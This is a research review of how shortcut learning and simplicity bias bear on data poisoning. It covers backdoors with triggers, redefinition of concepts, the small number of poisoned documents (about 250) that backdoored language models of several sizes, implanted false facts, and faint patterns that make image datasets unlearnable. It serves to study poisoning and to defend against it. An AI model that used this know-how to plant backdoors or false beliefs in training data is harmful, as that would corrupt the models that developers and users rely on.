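# How shortcut features affect the data poisoning of concepts in AI models

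## Concepts, shortcuts and poisoned data: the question and how to test it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. Shortcut learning, which happens without an attacker, is the tendency of neural networks to rely on whatever in the data is easiest to detect, even when it only tends to appear alongside the thing the developers want the network to recognise. The practical question is whether an attacker who plants something easy to learn would therefore need only a few examples to change what the model learns about a concept, such as what a dog looks like or whether regulators approved a medicine.

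Attackers can poison training data because developers gather much of it from places where anyone can write. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. A person with a few Reddit accounts could have added pages to that collection.

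### How a model gets a concept from examples

To train an image classifier to recognize things such as cows, developers collect photographs, label each one, and run a training procedure. The procedure compares the model's guess with the label, then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many adjustments, the guesses are usually right. A language model learns from text in much the same way, with the next word in place of the label. Neither kind of model is given a definition of "cow", so it can learn the concept only from regularities in its examples.

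A feature is a property of the input that a model can detect and use, such as a texture, a word, a shape or a patch of green. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks also use the word for a model's internal representation of such a property. Anthropic (2025) describes features in this sense as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". A concept representation is the broader pattern of internal activity and learned associations that a model uses to handle a concept. For "cow", it would include the response to hides and horns and, in a model that also handles text, links to milk, calves and farms.

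In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that high-level concepts need not line up with individual neurons, the network's small computing units. They also found, however, that neurons describe a language model's workings about as compactly as the special tools other researchers had built to replace them. In April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains representations of emotion concepts and that these causally influence its outputs. Poisoning could in principle alter such a representation, or it could leave the representation alone and attach something new beside it.

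### Cows on grass

Most photographs of cows show cows on grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting the animal, the grass, or a mixture of the two. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated the problem by running three photographs through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow", and for another waterside picture the closest label was "mammal".

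Beery and colleagues illustrated the problem with three photographs, and in the same paper they measured it using pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A classifier trained on pictures from some locations in the American Southwest made errors on 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to about 8% and 20%. Scenery therefore probably caused a good part of the errors, but even after cropping, the error rate at new locations was more than double the rate at familiar ones.

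Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a network might learn by the tests each rule passes. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns to use location, so it does very well on similar pictures but drops to guessing when the shapes move. Shape and location both fit the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from those pictures which rule was intended.

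Testing a model on a randomly held-out slice of the same data, as is usual, therefore cannot expose a shortcut. More data will not fix the problem either if the new images also show cows on grass.

A shortcut feature is easy to learn and predicts well in training but does not define the concept. Ease of learning and predictive power can vary separately, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them availability (how easily a model can extract and use the feature) and predictivity (how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data).

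Larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on image questions built around misleading correlations, and the best model answered 37.1% correctly. The questions were hard by design, since the benchmark started from errors that GPT-4o had made. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the baseline model reported an absent object in 56% to 65% of test images that contained only the object's usual surroundings. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) shows a similar shortcut in text, where language models rely on a sentence's syntax as a cue to its subject area.

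### Three things an attacker can want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The developer means to train on a dataset D but actually trains on D together with a planted set P. Attackers' purposes vary widely, and Jagielski and colleagues sort them by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which inputs it must still handle correctly.

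The crudest aim is to lower accuracy everywhere, for example by mislabelling photographs of all kinds until a classifier is useless. Security researchers call this an availability attack because it makes the model unavailable to its users; the term is unrelated to the availability of a feature. NIST notes that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal such attacks, since the scores fall. The other two aims both belong to targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on one chosen concept or input and leaves the rest intact.

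An added association ties a new response to a cue about which the clean data contain little or no information. The standard case is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that occurs only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input. Suppose someone adds a small, unusual mark to some photographs and labels them all "tractor". The trained model may then label any marked photograph "tractor", even one of a cow, but its concept of a cow is intact and it still recognises every unmarked cow.

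Redefinition changes how the model treats an existing concept in ordinary use, with no trigger. For example, a classifier labels an unaltered photograph of a cow as "horse", or an image generator draws something else when a user asks for a cow, which is the goal of the Nightshade attack. The attacker must overcome competing clean data, meaning examples that teach the model the correct association for the same concept, such as correctly labelled photographs of cows.

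Existing classifications have no settled place for redefinition. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from mislabelling that degrades overall performance to backdoors with triggers. The nearest older category is the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues, in which the attacker poisons the model's handling of a chosen group of similar inputs. With 126 planted data points, they produced 74% error on one group of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, while accuracy outside the group stayed close to normal. The attack resembles redefinition because it affects ordinary images with no trigger. But a cluster of similar images is not always a concept that a person would name, and a high error rate does not show that the model has replaced the old meaning with a new one.

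The term "concept poisons" is already in use, mostly for attacks in which a concept is the trigger or a quality of the output, rather than attacks that redefine a concept. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and classes 27 of them as concept poisons. In one attack it describes, restaurant reviews that mention a waitress get a sentiment label chosen by the attacker; in another, a system that summarises text slants its summaries. The review uses the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's input unchanged, and redefinition is roughly the result of aiming such an attack at a concept. A few studies fit this description. In one that the review cites, 100 to 500 politically slanted responses gave a model a bias that extended beyond the poisoned examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) includes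 "concept manipulation" among its demonstrations, with the chemical concept of aromaticity as the target.

### Counting the poison

The poison count is the number of planted examples, and the poison share is that number divided by the size of the training set. The two can give opposite impressions of the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) in all, to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion and trained on over 20 times more text. The attack worked about equally well on both.

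The attack appears 20 times more efficient when measured by the share of training data poisoned, but unchanged when measured by the number of poisoned documents. The choice of measure affects how worried one should be. If attackers needed a fixed share, the 13-billion-parameter model would have required about 5,400 documents at the small model's 0.0035%, or roughly 155,000 at the 0.1% that some earlier work assumed.

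The number of poisoned samples is also an incomplete measure. The 250 documents concerned a trigger, which rarely appears in honest text. When an attack targets an existing concept, the proportion of that concept's examples that are poisoned matters too. Suppose a collection of a million photographs includes 5,000 of cows, and an attacker adds 500 more cows labelled "horse". The poisoned photographs make up 0.05% of the collection, but one in 11 of the cow pictures. If the developer adds a million street scenes, the share of the collection halves and the proportion among cows stays the same. If the developer instead adds 5,000 correctly labelled cows, the share of the collection barely changes and the proportion among cows drops to one in 21. For redefinition, the proportion among cows looks like the better guide, which is consistent with NIST's account of subpopulation attacks, where the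 number of poisoned samples needed is proportional to the size of the targeted group.

### What would count as redefinition

A model that gives one wrong answer about cows has not necessarily acquired a new concept of them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies a more demanding standard to false facts implanted in language models. It tests whether an implanted fact carries over to related tasks, survives challenge, and looks like genuine knowledge inside the network. These tests suggest three conditions for poisoned concepts.

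- The behaviour changes on ordinary inputs, with no trigger present.
- The change spreads to related concepts. A model with a new idea of "cow" should also behave differently on "calf" and "cattle". Slocum and colleagues tested spread by implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F) and then asking for such things as smart-oven software and a bakery's maintenance budget.
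- Something measurable changes inside the model. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether the network represents a statement as true.

The last condition is there because behaviour can mislead. When Slocum and colleagues merely stated a false fact in a model's instructions, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it under questioning. Probes can also mislead. A standard probe classed many of these facts as true, and only a stricter probe could tell them from real knowledge.

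Redefinition can also be partial. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Many poisoning studies report an attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. When measured on ordinary inputs, this rate is evidence about only the first of the three conditions.

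The work on implanted facts shows that deep changes are possible, at least for plausible claims. It provides little evidence about how hard it would be for an attacker to make them, since the researchers controlled the training and used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

The hypothesis is that a network's preference for easily learned features reduces the number of planted examples an attacker needs to redefine a concept. It yields three predictions.

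1. **Poison carried by a more available feature needs fewer examples.** A fair test plants two sets of poison that match in count and predictivity and differ only in how easily the network picks up the feature. If both do equally well, the attack owes its success to something other than a shortcut.
2. **A concept with less competing clean data is cheaper to change.** Researchers can run the same attack on common and rare concepts or, better, remove honest examples of one concept and watch the required poison count. Support for this prediction is weak support for the hypothesis, because any learner that weighs evidence by quantity would behave the same way, shortcuts or no shortcuts.
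3. **Reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts raises the cost.** Methods for doing so exist. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, extra training on synthetic examples lifted accuracy to 78.4%, and the method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning* cut reports of absent objects to between 12% and 23%. Whether a model treated in this way also resists poison is a separate measurement.

The first and third predictions are ambiguous because "shortcut" has two meanings. It can mean a feature the model already uses, like the grass, or a feature that is missing from the clean data but that the model would learn quickly if someone planted it. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction between natural shortcuts and faint patterns that an attacker adds to images. Planted shortcuts still fit the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, because poisoning changes the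 training data, which makes clean pictures the unfamiliar ones.

Grass is already in most photographs of cows, so if an attacker changed what grass predicts, the effect would show up in ordinary use. However, thousands of clean pictures that link grass to cows would counteract the change. A new pattern has no existing association to overcome, so it should be easy to plant. But because it appears in no ordinary photograph, it would most naturally produce a backdoor and may leave the concept of a cow unchanged. The first prediction could therefore hold for new patterns and fail for redefinition. Defences may differ in the same way, because training a model to rely less on grass gives no obvious protection against a pattern it has not yet seen.

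## Controlled experiments on which features a network learns

The hypothesis that shortcuts make poisoning easier depends on the claim that, even without an attacker, trained networks tend to rely on simple features when more complex ones predict the label as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It is hard to test with photographs of cows, because nobody knows how many features a photograph contains or how well each one predicts the label. Researchers have therefore built datasets in which they control both.

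### One easy feature and many hard ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity by how many cuts a classifier needs to separate two labels using that feature. Suppose the feature is a single number, so that every example falls somewhere on a line. If the positive examples all lie on one side of some point and the negative examples on the other, one cut separates them, and the feature is simple. If the labels alternate in five bands along the line, the classifier needs four cuts, and the feature is more complex.

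Each example in one of their main datasets had 50 such numbers, one simple feature and 49 five-band features. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers trained networks, then scrambled features in the test data by replacing each example's value with one taken at random from another example. This keeps the feature's range of values but removes any connection to the label. They scored the networks by AUC, where 1.0 means the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 is chance.

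Scrambling the one simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' confidence in individual answers. The result held for three kinds of network and for a network trained with 249 complex features. The same networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy from them once the researchers deleted the simple one.

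An experiment with images had the same result. Each picture joined a handwritten digit (zero or one) to a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit and the vehicle both indicated the label. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In the experiment most relevant to poisoning, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy, and they left the complex features (now with seven bands) perfectly predictive. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100%. Networks trained on all the features used the noisy simple one, ignored the rest, and scored about 95%. Varying the learning rate, batch size and other training settings didn't change this.

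Two common remedies also failed on these datasets: combining the predictions of several independently trained networks, and adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. The resulting models still ignored every complex feature. This is some evidence against assuming that a general-purpose robustness method will reduce reliance on shortcuts, let alone resist poisoning.

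Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, but they only conjecture that the result holds beyond their own datasets.

### Trading predictivity against availability

In those experiments the networks used only one of the features. Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary predictivity and availability by degrees, so they generated each example in three steps.

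1. Pick a label, +1 or −1.
2. Draw two numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature, from bell curves centred on a positive value for one label and the matching negative value for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. Centres 1.28 standard deviations from zero give a predictivity of 0.9, and centres at 1.04 give 0.85.
3. Multiply each number by its own constant, spread it across 100 inputs in a random direction, and add the two results together.

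The constant in the last step is the feature's amplification, one of two ways the researchers control availability. Amplification adds no information about the label, so an ideal statistician would divide a feature amplified 64 times by 64 and use it like the original. The other way is nesting, in which the researchers pass a feature through some number of random network layers before adding it in, so that a model has to undo those layers to recover it.

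The two features correlate, so even an ideal classifier makes some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the shortcut (how closely a model's answers follow the shortcut's sign, minus how closely they follow the core feature's sign) and subtracted the reliance of the ideal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the ideal classifier

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the one with higher amplification. The bias persisted when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature, for instance when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, the core feature had 0.9, and the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. At those settings, the ideal classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override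 predictivity. However, a positive score only means that the model relied on the shortcut more than the statistics justify. This is a weaker result than Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored the better features completely.

Bias grew with the number of layers. Purely linear networks were close to unbiased, while networks with nonlinear units, which nearly all modern networks have, were more biased.

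The researchers then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on pictures with a circle and a square drawn on each. The colour of each shape carried one feature. Making the circle bigger made the network rely on it more, and at an availability ratio of four, the network still favoured the circle even when it was less predictive than the square. This suggests that classifiers use grass to recognise cows partly because grass usually covers more of the picture.

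Hermann and colleagues' last test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures (such as a waterbird on land) fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. They partly reversed the drop by making the background less available, for example by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour. This is close to the fair test of the first prediction, except that they measured reliance on a feature and planted no poison.

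### Why easy features are learned first

Hermann and colleagues and a more recent group explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. A very wide network learns separate patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, at different speeds. The error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

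Using this approach, Hermann and colleagues proved that a two-layer linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, while a network with ReLU units (the most common nonlinear kind) does. Their formula multiplies each feature's amplification by its class separation (the distance of its bell curves from zero) and compares the two products. By that formula, a 0.85-predictive shortcut overtakes a 0.9-predictive core feature when its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. However, the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The proof also assumes that examples of each class cluster tightly together.

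In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) drop the assumption of tight clusters and study training data in which most examples share a shortcut. In their version of Waterbirds, for example, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. They model the data as clusters of different sizes and show that, in a linear network, patterns associated with the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

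Being learned first wouldn't matter much if the network later caught up on everything else. Lim and colleagues show that it often doesn't. In the simplest case, where the clusters' centres point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a cluster's feature is

w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average spread within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%, both with m = 1. If V is 1, the weights are about 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster's feature has about five times the influence. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, and the imbalance almost disappears.

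The two groups reach different conclusions about linear networks because they tested different settings. Hermann and colleagues varied the amplification of a feature in tightly clustered data and found no bias. Lim and colleagues varied how common a feature is, let the clusters spread out, and found that even a linear network is biased towards the shortcut. Real images are spread out, so a linear model trained on them may also be biased.

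Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They identified by inspection which labelling the network was following. This labelling had higher availability than the true labels, meaning that it lined up better with the kernel's largest eigenvalues. In a separate test on handwritten digits, enlarging a corner patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised the patch's availability.

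By the same mathematics, attackers may face a trade-off between the amount of data they plant and the strength of its pattern. In the linear model, a cluster's contribution to the eigenvalue is its share of the data multiplied by the square of its distance from zero. A planted cluster one hundredth the size of another would therefore need a pattern ten times as strong to be learned as quickly. This is an extrapolation, because Lim and colleagues restrict their analysis to clusters at comparable distances from zero. It also applies only to the speed of learning, since final influence depends on distance in a different way in their formula.

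### How the amount of data changes the answer

None of this explains when a network will give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an answer based on compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for N images that they already have. You could send a model that predicts the labels, followed by the information needed to correct its mistakes. A crude model is short but needs many corrections, and a detailed model is long but needs few. The theory is that networks behave as if they were choosing the cheapest option overall:

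total cost = bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per example

The excess is how many more bits per label a model needs than the best possible predictions would. The total number of bits includes the model's description once and the excess once for every example.

Suppose a model that uses only the background takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.05 bits per example, while an accurate model takes 1,200 bits and wastes none. With 10,000 examples, the shortcut model's total is 700 bits, less than the accurate model's 1,200. The accurate model takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example, so its total is smaller once there are more than 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 examples.

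More data can also make things worse. Suppose the photographs came from a few hundred cameras, each with its own faint blemishes, and some cameras happened to see far more cows than others. A model that combined the look of the animal with a memorised list of blemishes would predict these photographs slightly better than the accurate model does, and it would fail on photographs from new cameras. Say it takes 6,200 bits to describe and saves a further 0.01 bits per example. This model now sets the standard for the best possible predictions, so the accurate model wastes 0.01 bits per example and the shortcut model 0.06. The total costs, in bits, are:

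| Examples | Background only | Accurate model | Animal plus camera blemishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1,300 | 6,200 |
| 20,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 6,200 | 2,200 | 6,200 |
| 500,000 | 30,200 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,200 | 11,200 | 6,200 |

Datasets of 20,000 to 500,000 examples favor the accurate model. Smaller datasets favor the background because it is simple, and larger ones favor the blemishes because they are slightly more predictive. Collecting more of the same data therefore ends the reliance on the background but eventually leads to reliance on the blemishes, which are also unreliable.

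Marty and colleagues tested which features a network learns using images of handwritten digits. Each image had three usable features: the shape of the digit, a colour that correlated with the label, and a small watermark drawn from a bank of patterns. To estimate each feature's description length, they trained a network on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the network's excess errors before it converged. A feature is "simple" in this sense if it can be learned from few examples, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by "available".

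Across the configurations tested, the dataset size at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. When colour was less reliable, networks switched to digit shape at a smaller dataset size, and when the bank of watermarks was larger, they switched to watermarks at a larger one. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change, probably because each model in the theory uses a single kind of feature and a real network can mix them. The theory also takes the difficulty of each feature from measurements on trained networks, so it can predict when a network will drop colour but doesn't explain why colour is easy.

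Marty and colleagues don't discuss poisoning, but their formula suggests that teaching a network a new pattern would take a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data. A pattern that appears only in poisoned examples saves bits only on those examples, so after a certain number of them it should save more bits than it takes to encode, however much clean data surrounds them. This number can be calculated directly in the solvable models discussed later. Redefining an existing concept looks harder on this view, because a false rule about cows also adds bits for every clean photograph of a cow.

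### From constructed data to ordinary data

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias only on specially constructed data, like that in the experiments above, where the features are easy to identify. They propose a test that works on any dataset. They look for a small set of directions in the input such that replacing everything outside them with content from another image barely changes the model's output. They then train a second model on only the part of the input outside those directions. If the second model is also accurate, that part contains useful information that the first model did not use.

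Networks with one hidden layer showed simplicity bias on this test when trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs, so the bias doesn't come only from artificial data. But a mathematical direction in the input may not correspond to anything a person would name, and the test can't show whether the network is using grass, fur or a mixture.

Constructed datasets have a more serious limitation as evidence about poisoning. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues, every training example contained the easy feature, and in the datasets of Lim and colleagues it matched the label about 95% of the time. A planted feature may appear in well under 1% of examples. These studies are good evidence about which feature a network learns when both are common, but they don't show how few examples are enough for a network to learn an easy feature.

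These experiments also mostly measure outputs, while redefinition is a change inside the model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that an easy feature accounts for much more of a network's internal activity than a hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated. This makes it more plausible that availability affects concept representations as well as answers. Still, a feature can account for much of a network's internal activity without redefining any concept.

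### Do language models have the same bias?

Language models are transformers, a different architecture from most of the networks above. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on natural language first learn relationships among small numbers of tokens (words or word fragments). They then stop improving on these while they continue to learn relationships among more tokens. *Position* (2026) describes similar evidence that language models match the frequencies of single tokens very early in training and learn about pairs soon afterwards. It also raises the possibility that models instead learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in the data we collect. Which explanation is right matters to a poisoner because a planted pattern can be simple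 but is rarely frequent.

Recent small-scale work suggests that simplicity bias is, if anything, stronger in transformers. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a bit from a string of other bits, some of which the researchers had flipped at random. The researchers designed the task so that a simpler, wrong rule did about as well as the correct one on the noisy strings. The transformers learned the simpler rule and so failed on clean strings. Adding a penalty for simple solutions let them learn the correct rule, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. The paper leaves open whether the same happens with natural language.

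*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) varied predictivity and availability separately, much as Hermann and colleagues had done. The label depended on whether an odd number of certain hidden bits were on. Longer strings made the feature less available, and random label errors made it less predictive. Small transformers handled low predictivity better than multi-layer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, but handled low availability worse. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

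In one of Paren's datasets, five easy features were each right 60% of the time and one hard feature was always right. With 8,000 training examples, neither kind of network learned to use the hard feature once that feature was long enough, usually ten bits or more. In another dataset, with two features, both kinds of network used the better one when they had at least 80,000 examples, as long as the transformers trained longer on more data. That fits the compression theory's claim that more data can overcome a shortcut. But more data sometimes hurt the transformers by slowing their learning, an effect the theory's formula doesn't include.

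The strength of the bias also depends on the training algorithm and the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows mathematically that a simplified form of Muon, a newer training algorithm, removes the tendency of some simple networks to learn one feature at a time. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, reduced the bias by changing the data instead. They used a small model to find examples that models learn late, then repeated them in training. This improved the accuracy of several language models on mathematics by up to 18% in relative terms. Neither group tested whether its change makes a model harder to poison. The change could instead make poisoning easier, since a model that learns rare and difficult patterns sooner might also learn rare planted ones sooner.

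*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of false facts. Krestnikov trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and all the wrong solutions the generator could have produced. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution about 49%, so it showed no preference for the truth. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, also shifted towards false answers when they could learn the rule that determined which false answer would appear.

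This looks like simplicity bias, since a consistent false rule is easier to learn than a list of unrelated mistakes. However, Krestnikov's direct test contradicted the compression explanation. If models reject errors because they take more information to describe, a false rule that requires memorising 64 constants should be easier to reject than a rule with only one. Instead, the correct solution's share fell from 56% with one constant to 51% with 64. The one-constant result is also an exception to the main finding, because the model somewhat favoured the correct solution over a consistent false rule.

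Consistent falsehoods are therefore probably a better choice for an attacker than random ones, though nobody has established why. But Krestnikov's models were trained on as many false solutions as true ones. An attacker who can plant only a few hundred documents can get near that ratio only on subjects that the honest data barely cover.

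## Image datasets spoiled by faint, easily learned patterns

Some researchers have altered ordinary photographs to make training fail. They add a pattern to every picture in a dataset and leave the labels correct. The patterns are too faint for people to notice but easy for a network to learn, and they differ between classes. A network trained on the altered pictures classifies them almost perfectly but may do little better than guessing on clean ones.

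This is an availability attack because it lowers a model's overall accuracy, but its inventors mostly present it as a form of protection. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts* (Yu and colleagues, first appeared in 2021) mentions a company that collected more than three billion face images without asking the people in them. If people could post photographs that look normal but ruin any model trained on them, companies would have less reason to collect them. Researchers call such data "unlearnable".

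### Different methods, similar patterns

By 2021 researchers had several ways of making these patterns. Some methods search for changes that make a model trained on the altered images do as badly as possible on clean ones. Error-minimising noise makes each training image as easy as possible to classify, so that the network has almost no error left to learn from. Error-maximising noise changes each image so that an already trained model gets it wrong. Both kinds of noise ruin training, which is odd because they have opposite objectives.

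Yu and colleagues found an explanation by studying the patterns without the pictures. They fitted a linear classifier, which gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest:

score of class k = w_k · δ + b_k

Here δ is the pattern written as a list of pixel values, w_k is a list of weights for class k, and b_k is a constant. Such a classifier is too simple for photographs and could fit only 49.9% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, but it fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the patterns from four leading methods. The patterns are therefore almost linearly separable by class, which makes them very easy to learn.

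This could have been a side effect of the methods rather than the reason they work. To test this, Yu and colleagues made patterns with no other property that could explain their effect. They generated random points in a separate cluster for each class, turned each point into blocks of colour, and made the blocks faint. This takes several seconds on one processor core and doesn't use the photographs. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the error-minimising method takes about half an hour.

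The table gives the results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

| Pattern added to every training image | Patterns a linear classifier can fit (%) | Network's accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.69 |
| DeepConfuse (optimised) | 100.0 | 28.77 |
| NTGA (optimised) | 100.0 | 33.29 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 19.93 |
| Error-maximising noise | 91.5 | 6.25 |
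| Synthetic blocks | separable by design | 13.54 |

The synthetic patterns did more damage than all but one of the optimised ones. They also worked on three other network designs. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they lowered accuracy from 67–77% to 11% or less. Separability therefore seems to be enough to spoil a dataset.

*Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (Evtimov, Covert and colleagues, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier, using simple patterns specific to each class, such as a few bright pixels or a visible watermark. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, each of these two patterns kept accuracy below 30%, while the same training on clean images gave more than 50%.

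Patterns need not be linearly separable to spoil training, however. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive patterns, in which a fixed rule determines each pixel's value from its neighbours. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of these patterns, a smaller share than of the clean images, yet the patterns still spoil training. This is probably because image networks detect local regularities from their first layer on. How easy a feature is to learn depends on the network, and linear separability is one way for a feature to be easy.

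### Does the network really use the pattern?

Low accuracy on clean images doesn't prove that a network relies on the pattern, since the pattern might have obscured the pictures it was trained on. Wu and colleagues ruled out that explanation for two kinds of pattern. With one of them, error-minimising noise, a network trained on clean images still correctly classified 94% of the altered images, so most of the information in the pictures was intact.

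The researchers then moved the patterns onto other pictures at random and counted an answer as right if it matched the pattern's class. The network trained on clean images scored about 10%, as expected. A network trained on images with error-minimising noise scored 48.97%, so it followed the pattern about half the time, even though most of the pictures belonged to a different class from the pattern.

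Their own pattern was a single pixel with the same position and colour in every picture of a class. Training on these pictures reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.01% to 15.56%, and in the shuffling test the network predicted the class associated with the pixel 72.43% of the time.

### Patterns that networks learn faster

If these patterns work because they are easy to learn, easier patterns should do more damage. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, compared 25 patterns on CIFAR-10. They measured learning speed by training a network on each pattern for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and noting the first epoch in which the training loss, a measure of error on the training images, fell below a fixed threshold.

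They also recorded the network's highest accuracy on clean images at any point in training. Earlier work had mostly reported the final accuracy, but a developer can use early stopping, which means keeping the best version of a network instead of the last one. The two measures can rank patterns differently. An optimised error-maximising pattern did severe damage by the end of training, when accuracy was 8.15%, but the network had reached 57.30% earlier. A pattern of four coloured blocks gave a higher final accuracy, 11.45%, but a much lower peak, 24.51%.

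Early stopping recovers much of the lost accuracy for some patterns and little for others. It also requires some clean pictures, because held-out pictures with the same patterns would not expose the shortcut.

Across the 25 patterns, those that networks learned faster gave lower peak accuracy. Every image contained the pattern being tested, so the number of poisoned examples was the same throughout, and most of the patterns indicated the class very reliably. The result supports the prediction that poison carried by a more available feature needs fewer examples. The support is only indirect, because the experiment measured the damage done by a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than the number needed for a given amount of damage.

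The measure of speed also has a problem. If a network ignores a pattern and learns from the pictures instead, its training loss will fall slowly, because pictures are harder to learn, and its peak accuracy will be high, because it has learned what the pictures show. Slow learning would then be a result of the pattern's failure rather than the cause. A better test would measure how quickly a network learns the patterns by themselves and use that to predict the damage.

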